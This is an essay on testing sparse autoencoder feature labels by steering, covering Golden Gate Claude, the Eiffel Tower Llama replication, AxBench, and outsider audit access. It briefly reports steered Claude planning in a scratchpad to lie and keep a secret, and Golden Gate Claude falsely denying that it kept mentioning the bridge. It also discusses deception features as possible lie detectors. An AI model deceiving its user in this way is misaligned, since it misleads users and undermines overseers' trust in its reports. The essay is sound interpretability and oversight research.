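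A feature's effect can also vary with the text around it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from many contexts in Gemma 2 and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Few features had the same kind of effect in every context. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in operations such as copying a word, but even their effects usually went in several directions. The bridge feature is probably of the factual kind. When ordinary Claude reads about the bridge, the feature may help it recall a date, a colour or a nearby town, depending on the sentence. Holding the feature at an extreme value in every conversation would hide most of that variety.

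### One feature at many strengths

The public saw the bridge feature steered at only one strength, but a feature may have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this with a "steering grid". Each cell combines one of several positive and negative strengths with a single feature, several features together, or a random direction. They argue that the usual way to check a label covers only one cell of this grid.

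Pushing up a Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" got rid of the disclaimers. Pushing it down had nearly the same effect, reducing them from 87.5% of answers to 72.9% and then to 3.1%. If the label had described the feature's effect, only pushing it down should have reduced disclaimers.

The Qwen result is hard to interpret because steering also damaged the text. At the strength that produced the contemplative voice, only 12 of 96 answers avoided repeated phrases and kept a normal range of vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for looping or very short text found no problems.

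A similar feature in Gemma 2 gave a cleaner result. When the researchers pushed it down moderately, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%. The model also spoke as "we" in all 36 steered answers, compared with 5.6% of ordinary ones, while its vocabulary stayed almost as varied as before. Nothing in the feature's label, which came from texts that activate it, suggested this shift to "we".

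Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't know how common such features are. They screened 50 Qwen features for the same kind of switch and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen could easily have missed some. The bridge feature could simply produce more text about the bridge as its strength rises. Anthropic's two published observations, the paper's example and the public model, are too few to show how the feature's effect changes with strength.

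### Why researchers compare features with random directions

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disrupt its behaviour. To find out whether an effect is specific to a particular feature, researchers can steer the model just as strongly in a random direction and compare the results.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with three of Qwen's features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing all three at once disrupted unrelated tasks. For example, a recipe for tomato soup kept its layout, but meaningless codes replaced some of the content. The researchers wanted to know whether any disturbance of that size would do the same.

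They matched the size of the disturbance in two ways. One was the length of the steered vector divided by the length of the original. The other was the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle from the original vector. If the push is k times as long as that vector, then:

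length ratio = √(1 + k²)

cosine = 1 ÷ √(1 + k²)

With k = 1.2, the ratio comes to about 1.56 and the cosine to about 0.64. The researchers measured ratios between 1.50 and 1.58 and a cosine of 0.64 for the three features together, for the philosophy feature alone at twice the strength, and for the random directions. So in each case the push was probably a little longer than the vector it changed.

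The meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers when the researchers suppressed all three features, in 1 of 90 when they suppressed only the philosophy feature, and in 6 of 2,400 when they used 50 random directions. On the soup recipe alone, the codes appeared in 4 of 12 answers with the three features suppressed and in 2 of 400 with the random directions. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three features, chosen to produce a push of the same size, and none of the 360 answers contained the codes. The effect therefore depended on which features the researchers suppressed as well as on how hard they pushed.

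The random directions reduced the variety of Qwen's vocabulary by about a third, as much as suppressing the philosophy feature did. In Llama 3.1, random directions of a similar size did little damage, while both the single feature and the set of three often broke the text.

The same comparison would have been useful for Golden Gate Claude, which talked about the bridge and also misunderstood its users. If random pushes of the same length had caused the misunderstandings without the talk about the bridge, the size of the push would explain the misunderstandings and its direction would explain the talk about the bridge. The Llama results are a reason not to assume this, since pushing along a feature can do more damage than an equally large random push. Anthropic could have run this test on Claude with questions users were already asking. The test would have strengthened the evidence for the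 feature's influence, but the researchers would still have had to measure how strongly the feature activated while unsteered Claude processed new text to find out what it responds to.

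## Whether one chosen feature supports the other labels

Even a perfect test of the bridge label would test only one feature. Anthropic ended its announcement by saying that the technique could also be applied to features for dangerous code, criminal activity and deception. This is literally true, since any SAE feature can be clamped with just a direction and a number. But someone who has just watched the bridge feature work may also conclude that the features labelled "deception" represent deception. The demonstration supports that conclusion only if the accuracy of the bridge label is a fair guide to the accuracy of the others.

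### One success among 12 million features

The bridge feature was not picked at random from the roughly 12 million working features in the largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues wrote that it and the three features they introduced with it were "not intended to be a representative example of all features in our SAEs." At that point in the paper, they wanted only to show that interpretable features exist. One good example is enough for that, but not to show that most features have good labels.

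A random sample would support a broader claim. Suppose that a fraction p of all labels are wrong and that someone checks n random features. The probability of finding no wrong labels is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 100 and p = 3%, this comes to about 4.8%. A clean result would therefore be unlikely if 3% or more of the labels were wrong, so it would put the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. (Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.) The limit hardly depends on the size of the SAE, so with 12 million labels, up to about 360,000 could still be wrong.

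A single success with a randomly chosen feature is almost no evidence about the other labels, because with n = 1 the exact formula only puts the failure rate below 95%. A hand-picked success doesn't provide even that limit. If only one label in 1,000 were right, the SAE would have 12,000 well-labelled features, and researchers who looked through 5,000 random features would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic could have given the same demonstration whether nearly all its labels were right or nearly all were wrong, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1. Casper's charge of cherry-picking matters most here, and it applies even if nobody hid a failure.

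The demonstration is one clear success, which is good evidence that SAEs can find something meaningful in a model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet. Before May 2024, someone could reasonably have doubted even that.

Templeton and colleagues also ran some steering tests on the safety labels. In an appendix, they compared features with steering vectors built from a few example texts. The vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code. But the researchers began with seven examples in which steering the feature had already worked, so the comparison favours features. It also leaves out how many features they tried to steer to get these seven.

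Even a random sample of all the features would provide little evidence about the safety labels. The paper's appendix lists 90 features that might matter for safety, 68 of them from the largest SAE. A random sample of 100 features from 12 million would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including any of the 68, so every one of those labels could be wrong without affecting the result. To test the safety labels, someone would have to sample from that list or check all 90.

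### What Anthropic published about random features

Templeton and colleagues did test some random features. They had Claude 3 Opus write explanations of 100 features and 100 individual neurons, then use those explanations to predict activations it had not yet seen. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features. Random features also scored higher for specificity than neurons in the previous layer. The researchers read examples for 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

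This comparison is evidence that the method works better than reading neurons, but the rule of three doesn't apply to it because the researchers published histograms of the scores without setting a pass mark or counting failures. Neurons are also an easy standard to beat, since they often mix unrelated concepts, which was one reason to use SAEs. The comparison didn't involve steering, so it didn't test whether the features influence the model's output.

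In later experiments on Pythia, a family of small open models, researchers randomised the models' weights and trained SAEs on the randomised models. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar to those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing about bridges or deception, so high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

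Outsiders could judge Anthropic's features for themselves in an online browser that accompanied the paper. Templeton and colleagues explain that clicking on a feature's number brought up a larger, random set of texts on which the feature was active. If someone read all 1,000 random features on display from the largest SAE and found a short description that fit each one, they could estimate that fewer than about 0.3% of that SAE's features lack such a description.

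In the browser, unlike in the chat, users could see how strongly many features responded to ordinary text and could come across features that made no sense.

Readers of the browser still had to trust that Anthropic had picked the 1,000 features at random and displayed the values its SAE had produced. The browser also showed only texts on which a feature was active, so readers couldn't use it to find out whether a feature labelled "deception" had stayed off during a lie. Visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring open models, can also try their own sentences and steer features.

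### The Rwanda feature and the missing safety features

Some readers found problems in the published examples and labels. One questioned the paper's "Rwanda" label for feature 34M/805282 in a set of notes. All five printed examples contain the word "Rwanda", but by this reader's account the highlighting skipped it. The reader found the label implausible if the feature didn't activate on the country's name at all.

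The paper's discussion of its California feature suggests a possible answer. That feature is most active on the text that follows the word "California", not on the word itself. A token's vector can carry information from earlier tokens, so a feature might represent the fact that a passage is about Rwanda without responding to the name. The label "Rwanda" would then describe the subject fairly but mislead anybody who expected the feature to detect the word. Outsiders could not test this, which would involve running new sentences about Rwanda through the model, with and without the name, and comparing them with sentences about a neighbour such as Burundi.

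The critic who had objected to naming the bridge feature after its strongest activations posted *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* soon after Golden Gate Claude went offline. In it, the critic asked whether SAEs reliably find the features that matter. This question is separate from specificity, because every label could be right even if the SAE had missed an important feature.

The critic took the 22 features in the paper's safety appendix that came from the smallest SAE and looked for counterparts among the features from the largest. Seven had counterparts, including a feature for biological weapons, but 15 did not, including features for phishing, spying and political revolution. The critic concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, so whether an SAE finds a crucial feature may depend on the random starting point of its training.

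A commenter replied that the appendix was not exhaustive. The commenter was 80% confident that the largest SAE had counterparts for at least some of the 15, but said that nobody could check this without Anthropic's support. The critic accepted that the appendix might be incomplete, but wondered how Anthropic had put it together, since it contained neatly matched pairs and didn't look like the result of random checking.

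The paper partly explains this. Its researchers mainly searched for features with targeted prompts, sometimes adding contrasting prompts to filter out features that were active for unrelated reasons. The resulting list leaves out anything nobody searched for, so a feature's absence is only weak evidence that the SAE lacks it. The matches also depend on judgement. The critic found no counterpart for a feature about betrayal and friends turning on each other, but the appendix lists a feature from the largest SAE for people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. Counting that pair would bring the matches to 8 of 22.

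The paper has better evidence elsewhere for the critic's broader worry. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They also found that an SAE was more likely to have a feature for a concept that came up often in text. For the largest SAE, the chance passed 50% at a frequency of slightly less than one in 12 million.

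The Golden Gate Bridge is a fairly easy case because it is a famous landmark. A chatbot misleading its own user may be a harder one, because Anthropic didn't train the SAE on Claude's dialogue data.

### What would count for or against an abstract label

Anyone can see a bridge in a pretzel recipe. The subjects in Anthropic's last paragraph are harder to recognise, though not equally so.

A programmer can check whether code is unsafe. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for unsafe code to 5 times its maximum and had Claude write a short program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into memory. The text has 13 characters, and the programming language C adds a marker at the end, so the copy needs 14 bytes. The steered model reserved only 13, causing a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. It also failed to release the memory afterwards, whereas Claude released it without steering.

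The flaw fits the label, but strong steering can damage a model, and a damaged model might miscount a byte whichever feature the researchers clamped. It is much less likely to start talking about a particular bridge. As an invented example, if the right feature produces such a flaw in 50% of programs and other features at the same strength do so in 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 5, compared with the 2,000 used earlier for the bridge and tax law. Clamping several unrelated features and asking for the same program would show whether they produce such flaws that often.

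The criminal example is easier to recognise. Ordinary Claude refused to write an email requesting money. With a scam-email feature clamped to 10 times its maximum, it wrote an urgent appeal for $1,000,000 that promised repayment with interest. But a feature that only weakened Claude's refusals might have produced a similar email, since the user had asked for one requesting money.

Deception is the hardest of the three because a lie can look exactly like a mistake. Golden Gate Claude falsely told riceissa that it hadn't kept mentioning the bridge, although the feature Anthropic had clamped was supposed to represent a bridge. If Anthropic had said it was clamping a deception feature, users could have quoted the same denial as proof that the label was right.

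The label "deception" can also mean several things. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Most of the labels in their deception category describe subjects a text might discuss, such as people misleading others. If the label means only that, a model with the feature clamped might write about con artists while being honest with its user. If it means that Claude uses the feature to deceive people, clamping it should make the model mislead its user, perhaps without mentioning deception.

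The table sets out what a reader might look for in each case.

| Label | Would support it | Would count against it | Could also cause the supporting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Talk of the bridge | Talk of some other subject | A feature for San Francisco |
| Unsafe code | Security flaws | Sound code, or only harmless errors | General damage from steering |
| Deception, as a subject | Writing about lies and tricks | No more of this than usual | A feature for crime or betrayal |
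| Deception, as an act | Statements the model can be shown to know are false | Honest answers where lying would be easy | Confusion or invented explanations |
| Internal conflict | Weighing incompatible aims | Simple answers to real dilemmas | General hesitation or caution |

One of the paper's experiments comes closer to testing deception as an act. The researchers clamped a feature for secrecy to 5 times its maximum and let Claude write out its reasoning in a scratchpad. Claude planned there to lie to the user and keep a secret, which makes it much less likely that a false answer was just an error. Visitors to claude.ai could not see Golden Gate Claude's reasoning in this way.

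The wording of an abstract label can also make a feature sound more or less alarming. The main text of the paper calls feature 34M/29589962 "Treacherous turns", a phrase that AI safety researchers use for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The appendix calls the same feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Its printed examples, none of which is about AI, include a company that changes its behaviour after a takeover, a platform that adds advertisements once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. Both labels fit, but someone who saw only the first might think Anthropic had found a plan for rebellion in the model.

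### The forgotten word

The difficulty is clearest in an experiment that Templeton and colleagues present as a case study in detecting and correcting deception. They asked Claude to forget a word they had given it. Claude can't do this, because the word is still in the text it is processing, but it normally says it has.

The researchers looked at the features active just before Claude's final response and noticed one that they describe as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum before the response, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget information. Claude also answered truthfully when they clamped a different feature, for openness and honesty.

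The result shows that both features can influence whether Claude keeps up the pretence. It is much weaker evidence for their labels, because the honest answer doesn't distinguish the two features, and the experiment would have looked just as successful if the researchers had accidentally swapped the labels.

"Openness and honesty" at least predicts the answer that Claude gave, whereas "internal conflict" is compatible with almost any answer. Claude could have said it was torn between obeying and telling the truth, or it could have been more evasive, since people in a dilemma often avoid the question. Because either response would also have fitted "internal conflict", the answer Claude gave provides little support for that label.

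The features near the "inner conflict" feature suggest how broad its label is. Anthropic reported nearby features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Templeton and colleagues also found nearby regions for balancing trade-offs, legal conflict, reluctance and guilt. A request that Claude can't carry out might plausibly activate a feature for logical inconsistency even if Claude is in no sense conflicted about lying.

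Both labels could still be right. Strengthening a representation of the clash between the request and what Claude can do might lead it to mention the clash, and strengthening honesty might lead it to give the same answer. To test this, researchers could clamp each feature where the labels predict different behaviour. The conflict feature should make Claude dwell on the difficulty of choosing when someone asks which of two good job offers to accept, and the honesty feature should make it more candid when someone asks for an opinion of a bad poem.

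Researchers would also need to know how often other features break the pretence. Perhaps clamping many of them at that moment to twice their maximum would disturb Claude enough to stop it from playing along. Templeton and colleagues don't report trying unrelated features. The open-source project *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a more systematic approach called intervention scoring, which rates how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. It runs on models with open weights, so outsiders could use it on many features instead of relying on a few examples.

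### From steering to a lie detector

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work on safety-related features "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They also warned against reading too much into the features that are active when someone asks Claude about itself. They describe one of these as representing AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They suggested that Claude might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it is trained to be harmless.

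That caution matters for one of the uses they hoped for, reliably detecting whether a model is lying. Steering a feature, as Anthropic did with the bridge, tests whether it influences the model's output. A lie detector would monitor when the feature becomes active without changing it, so it would depend on the feature's specificity and sensitivity. The October 2024 study had already found features whose effects went beyond the subjects of their labels, so success in steering is a poor substitute for measuring specificity and sensitivity directly.

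The critic's *Comments* makes a similar distinction using the feature for errors in code. The critic argued that even if people understand a feature only at its strongest, they might still get a useful result by clamping it there. But if they shut down an AI whenever the code-error feature became active, they would get too many false alarms, because the feature also responds weakly to other things. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. Setting a threshold for deception would be harder, because people would need a set of conversations in which they already knew when the model was lying.

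## Repeating the demonstration on open models

People outside Anthropic could not rerun its experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, but they could try the same method on an open model, where they can choose the feature and steering strength, read the activations, and count failures as well as successes.

The closest public attempt is *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), published on 18 November 2025. Louapre works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly reproduced Golden Gate Claude in the eighteen months since Anthropic took it down. He lives in Paris, so he tried to make a model keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower.

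### Finding a feature for the tower

Louapre used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and SAEs that other researchers had already trained on it. He searched the labels on Neuronpedia and found 19 features, spread over seven layers, whose top-activating examples were clearly about the tower. Anthropic had taken its bridge feature from the middle of Claude, so he looked in the middle of Llama too. Layer 15 had one clear candidate, feature 21576.

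The feature activates most strongly on "el", the last token of "Eiffel", and its top examples come from chat transcripts about trips to Paris. It is active on about 0.007% of tokens, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

### How to score an obsession

Louapre wanted a number for how well the steering worked, so he borrowed a scoring scheme from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing methods of steering. A second language model reads each answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 on three scales:

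- **Concept:** whether the answer refers to the Eiffel Tower.
- **Instruction:** whether it is a reasonable response to the request.
- **Fluency:** whether it reads well.

The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An ordinary average would have favoured leaving the model unsteered, because a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the tower would score (0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.33. With the harmonic mean, that answer scores 0, as does a page that only repeats "Eiffel".

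The requests came from Alpaca Eval, a public set of about 800 general instructions. Louapre used a random half for tuning and the other 400 for the final test. For comparison, he tested ordinary Llama, using a system prompt to instruct it to include a recognisable reference to the tower in every response.

### A narrow working range

His first trials, on Neuronpedia's website, were discouraging because the strength that worked for one question failed for another. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

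He then tried a range of strengths on 50 requests. Below 5, Llama behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and attention to the request fell quite abruptly. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote things like "E E E E E". The best setting was 8.5, about 1.8 times the feature's maximum.

Anthropic's published examples mostly used 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activation. For this feature that would be roughly 25 to 50, but Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He didn't know why Anthropic could use such high multiples.

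One possible explanation is that multiples of the maximum are the wrong thing to compare. The damage probably depends more on the length of the push relative to the vector it changes. In layer 15 of Llama, the best strength was about half the length of a typical residual stream vector, so a typical vector there has a length of roughly 16. If a push of half the vector's length is at right angles to it, the cosine between the original and steered vectors is 0.89, so the steered vector still points mostly in the original direction. Ten times the maximum would be a push about three times as long as the vector, and the cosine would fall to 0.32. The later layers would then receive mostly the Eiffel Tower direction.

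Llama's tower feature can reach about 30% of the typical vector's length on its own. If the bridge feature in Claude reached only about 5%, then 10 times its maximum would be a push of half the typical length, the same as the one that worked in Llama. This is a guess, and Claude may also tolerate more steering because it is a larger model.

### 0.44 against 1.67

On the 400 test requests, the steered Llama scored 0.44 on average. Ordinary Llama with the system prompt scored 1.67.

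The average overall score for steering was 0.44. Since the lowest overall score above zero is 1, at least 56% of the answers got a zero for concept, instruction or fluency. The averages on the separate scales were higher, at 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency.

The prompted model was also much more fluent, with a score of 1.55. Louapre did notice, though, that it seemed to mention the tower mechanically, without working it naturally into the answer.

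### Clamping, repetition and extra features

Until then he had steered by adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction. He then tried clamping at the same value of 8.5, and Llama mentioned the tower more often without getting worse at anything else.

The choice between adding and clamping matters less at high strengths. At 10 times a feature's maximum, the two differ by at most a tenth, and at 5 times by at most a fifth. At Llama's setting of 8.5, which is only 1.8 times the maximum, the choice can matter a good deal. On a token where the feature is already at 4.77, adding brings it to 13.27, well into the range that produced gibberish, while clamping holds it at 8.5. Louapre suggested two reasons why clamping helps, though he hasn't tested either. It may prevent such peaks, and it may counteract features elsewhere in the model that suppress the tower once it becomes too prominent. The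 second idea might explain answers where the model claims to be the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back.

Much of the lost fluency came from repetition. Louapre made the model's word choices less random and added a modest penalty for tokens it had already used. The text became more fluent and followed the requests better, with no fewer references to the tower. Wu and colleagues had left a repetition penalty out of their benchmark because it often doesn't resemble normal use. The penalty also makes the result a little harder to interpret, since part of the improvement comes from repairing the text rather than from the feature.

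Finally, Louapre steered several tower features at once. Anthropic's researchers had suggested that they needed such high strengths because they were changing only one feature. If so, raising related features too should help. Louapre tried two features and then eight, from layers 11 to 23, and used an automated search to find a strength for each. The overall score barely improved. Fluency and instruction following went up a little, but references to the tower went down.

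He thought the features might be redundant, or that noisy scores had made the search miss the best combination. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern more generally. As researchers steer more of the top-ranked features, performance often levels off or falls, and some random subsets of those features do better than the highest-ranked ones, which suggests that the choice of features matters more than the number.

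Even after these changes, a plain instruction worked better than steering. Louapre mentions that about 20% of prompts scored zero on at least one scale. This figure must refer to one of the improved versions.

### AxBench and the case against SAE steering

Ten months earlier, Wu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a much larger test. They steered two sizes of the open model Gemma 2, using hundreds of labelled features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for those models. On average, SAE steering scored 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting and 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Clamping, which helped on Llama, scored 0.088 on Gemma, even lower than adding.

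These numbers are hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in conversation after conversation. Part of the difference may come from how the benchmark scores answers. Jørgensen and Hansen print an answer from a Gemma model steered with a "China" feature. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The answer got 2 for concept and 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0. Golden Gate Claude became popular for answers like this one, and Willison's pretzel recipe, which contained no pretzels, might also have scored zero.

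A zero is fair when judging whether steering is a good way to control a chatbot. The concept score is more relevant for testing a feature label, and Jørgensen and Hansen use it for that purpose, but it can be too strict. They found that a model with a "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. Louapre's judge sometimes did not count Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower.

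The other likely problem was the labels. Wu and colleagues used descriptions written by a language model, and they acknowledged that poor labels could account for part of the result. If a feature's label is wrong, steering it will fail the test even when the feature clearly affects the output.

### What changed by 2026

Two later papers raised the scores by choosing features more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* kept the benchmark's labels but dropped features with low output scores, meaning those that did little to promote the words associated with their direction. The table gives its results for Gemma 2 9B and the figures it quotes from Wu and colleagues.

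| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Hand-built steering vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, which is true compared with the original result. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered rerun, the filtered score was higher by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before any filtering, perhaps because the rerun used different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. The filter also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for prompting and LoRA still average over all concepts, so the comparison favors the filtered features.

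The filter could also discard useful features. Neuronpedia's list of the words that feature 21576 most directly promotes includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", but nothing about Paris. A researcher who relied on that list might well have rejected the feature behind the Eiffel Tower Llama.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels, using their Stack Exchange tags. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a separate strength for each feature. They say the original benchmark used one strength for all features. With these changes, features from several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA reference, which puts them near 0.6, though prompting still worked better.

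As a control, they also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were about as low as those in the original benchmark, so a more generous judge probably doesn't explain the improvement. The new labels may have made the task easier, since tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automatic descriptions, and prompting improved with them too. But on the concept score alone, steering nearly caught up with prompting, which it had not done with the random features.

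Jørgensen and Hansen also found that filtering features by output score made only a modest difference to their results. Features chosen by their method steered better than random ones even without that filter and with the original Neuronpedia labels. This suggests that, at least in this model, a close match between a feature's activity and a familiar subject is itself a sign that the feature will steer well. That is somewhat reassuring about the bridge feature, which Anthropic chose for such a match.

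Their success did not extend to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they could not steer well with Llama Scope, another public set of SAEs. Louapre used different SAEs to make the same model talk about the Eiffel Tower. The two projects also differed in their features and scoring, so the SAEs may not be the only reason for the different results, but the same model can evidently look steerable in one project and not in another.

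### The public tools

Most of this work depends on a few free resources. Visitors to Neuronpedia can test sentences, steer features and search for features by label. Louapre writes that the site hosts work from several contributors, including Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. On its *AxBench* page, people can browse labelled directions that the benchmark's researchers made for Gemma 2 9B using their own method. For experiments the website doesn't support, researchers can download the models and SAEs and change the activations with their own code. Louapre has published the code he used.

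Gemma Scope is still widely used, and a newer collection, Qwen-Scope, serves the same purpose for the Qwen models. In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used both collections to build an AI agent that labels features and tests its own labels. For each label, the agent writes sentences that should activate the feature and closely related sentences that should not. The label passes only if at least 80% of each set behaves as predicted. The agent also steers the feature to check a separate description of its effect.

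For a bridge feature, the second set might include sentences about the Bay Bridge or Alcatraz. A visitor to claude.ai in May 2024 could not run such a test, but anyone can now run it on a feature in Gemma. Liu and colleagues report that the input and output descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where their agent found reliable descriptions of both. Their agent also chose better features for steering than the output-score filter did. The models in these experiments are small, however. The Qwen-Scope SAEs they used, for example, belong to a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

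### What replication supports

The Eiffel Tower Llama makes Anthropic's account of Golden Gate Claude more believable. Someone without access to Claude took a feature labelled as a landmark, forced it on, and got a chatbot that mentioned the landmark in answers to unrelated requests and sometimes claimed to be the landmark. Before that, a sceptic could have argued that the method would never produce such a chatbot and that Anthropic must have used a hidden prompt.

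The comparison with prompting also gives some evidence on whether Golden Gate Claude was steered or just prompted, which its users could only guess at. Llama wrote well and followed requests when prompted to mention the tower, but steering made it clumsier and more likely to lose track of what the user had asked. Golden Gate Claude's misunderstandings look more like those of the steered Llama. The evidence is modest, because Llama is a different and probably much smaller model, and a prompt could ask for clumsiness.

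Because the range of strengths that work is narrow, a failure at one strength is weak evidence against a label. Louapre would have seen no effect if he had tried feature 21576 only at strength 4, and gibberish if he had tried it only at 14. Either result might have led him to reject a label that seems to be right. A success is better evidence, though less so when researchers had to search for a strength that works.

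None of this shows that the label on feature 34M/31164353 is right. If Anthropic had mislabelled the feature and it really represented San Francisco's landmarks in general, Louapre would have obtained the same results, because nothing he measured depends on Claude.

A closer imitation wouldn't change this. A Golden Gate Bridge feature found in Llama and clamped at 10 times its maximum would still be a direction in another model, found by another SAE, and clamping it might cause a much larger or smaller change relative to that model's activations. We can't even assume that features from two SAEs correspond. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

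Open models can help indirectly. If researchers tested many features with labels written, like Anthropic's, from top-activating examples, and tested them all in the same way, the share of correct labels would be a starting estimate for a label in Claude that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Results so far suggest that this share depends heavily on how researchers choose the features. Random features with automatic labels did badly on Gemma, while features chosen because they closely matched a common subject did well. The bridge feature belongs with the second group, but many of the abstract safety labels have no comparable set of tagged texts to match them against.

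## What access would let outsiders test labels on a closed model

Tests on Llama or Gemma can't settle what a feature in Claude represents, so someone has to test Claude itself. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet from its own service in July 2025, so outsiders would probably need the company's help even to prompt the unmodified model. Anthropic's researchers still had the model for the introspection experiments that Lindsey published that year.

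Before Golden Gate Claude, Stephen Casper (who later reviewed Anthropic's paper) and his colleagues argued that auditors need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. Black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs, find only the failures that somebody thinks to write an input for. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) cite that argument in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* and give a working example. They had language models make simulated decisions, such as rating loan applicants, after removing or neutralizing explicit mentions of gender. Then they pushed the models' activations along a direction for gender and recorded whether the decisions changed. The decisions often depended substantially on gender, even where swapping gendered words in the text had suggested little or no bias. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so outsiders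 could have detected it without white-box access if they had known what to test.

An auditor with that much access can build a direction without using the developer's labels. Several levels of access fall between that and the chat window on claude.ai.

### From a chat window to the weights

Each row of this table except the last adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Influence | Specificity and sensitivity | Provenance |
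|---|---|---|---|
| Chat at one strength | One label, if the company's description is true | No | No |
| Strength control | How the effect grows and where it breaks down | No | Slightly |
| Choice of feature by number | Many labels, including close neighbours | No | Slightly |
| Random directions | Whether the direction matters or only the size of the push | No | No |
| Activation values on the tester's own text | Nothing new | Yes, if the values are genuine | No |
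| The SAE and the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the tester's own copy |
| Review under confidentiality | Yes, for the reviewer | Yes, for the reviewer | Yes, if the reviewer can inspect the running system |

A strength control would let a user turn the feature off and get ordinary Claude as a baseline in the same window. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature worked only in a narrow range of strengths, and a user could look for such a range instead of relying on the company's chosen setting. Faking the effect with hidden prompts would also take more work, because the company would need a prompt for every setting.

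The numbers on the slider would need a scale. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the residual stream vectors they steered, which was about 1,577 in Qwen and 35 in Llama. A push of 10 is therefore about 0.6% of a typical vector's length in one model and 29% in the other. For Claude, Templeton and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that their average squared length was D, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A typical vector is then about √D long. If m is a feature's maximum and k is the multiple used for clamping, the push has a relative length of about:

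r = km ÷ √D

The paper gives k as 10 for the bridge example, but Anthropic withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons. Readers therefore can't calculate r, which measures how drastic the change was.

If testers could choose features by number, they could draw their own random sample and estimate how often labels fail. They could also ask the same questions while steering the bridge feature and its neighbours. Steering along random directions would show how much of the change came from the size of the push. Testers can't write out a direction without knowing D, but they could supply a random number for the company's software to turn into a direction by a published recipe. Random directions can also cause damage, as the Qwen results showed, so testers would still have to compare the kind of damage.

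None of this tests what a feature responds to. For that, testers need to submit their own text and get back the feature's activation. One value per passage would be enough, which would also avoid revealing how Claude splits text into tokens. (Anthropic used a simplified tokenizer in its paper, again to protect the model.)

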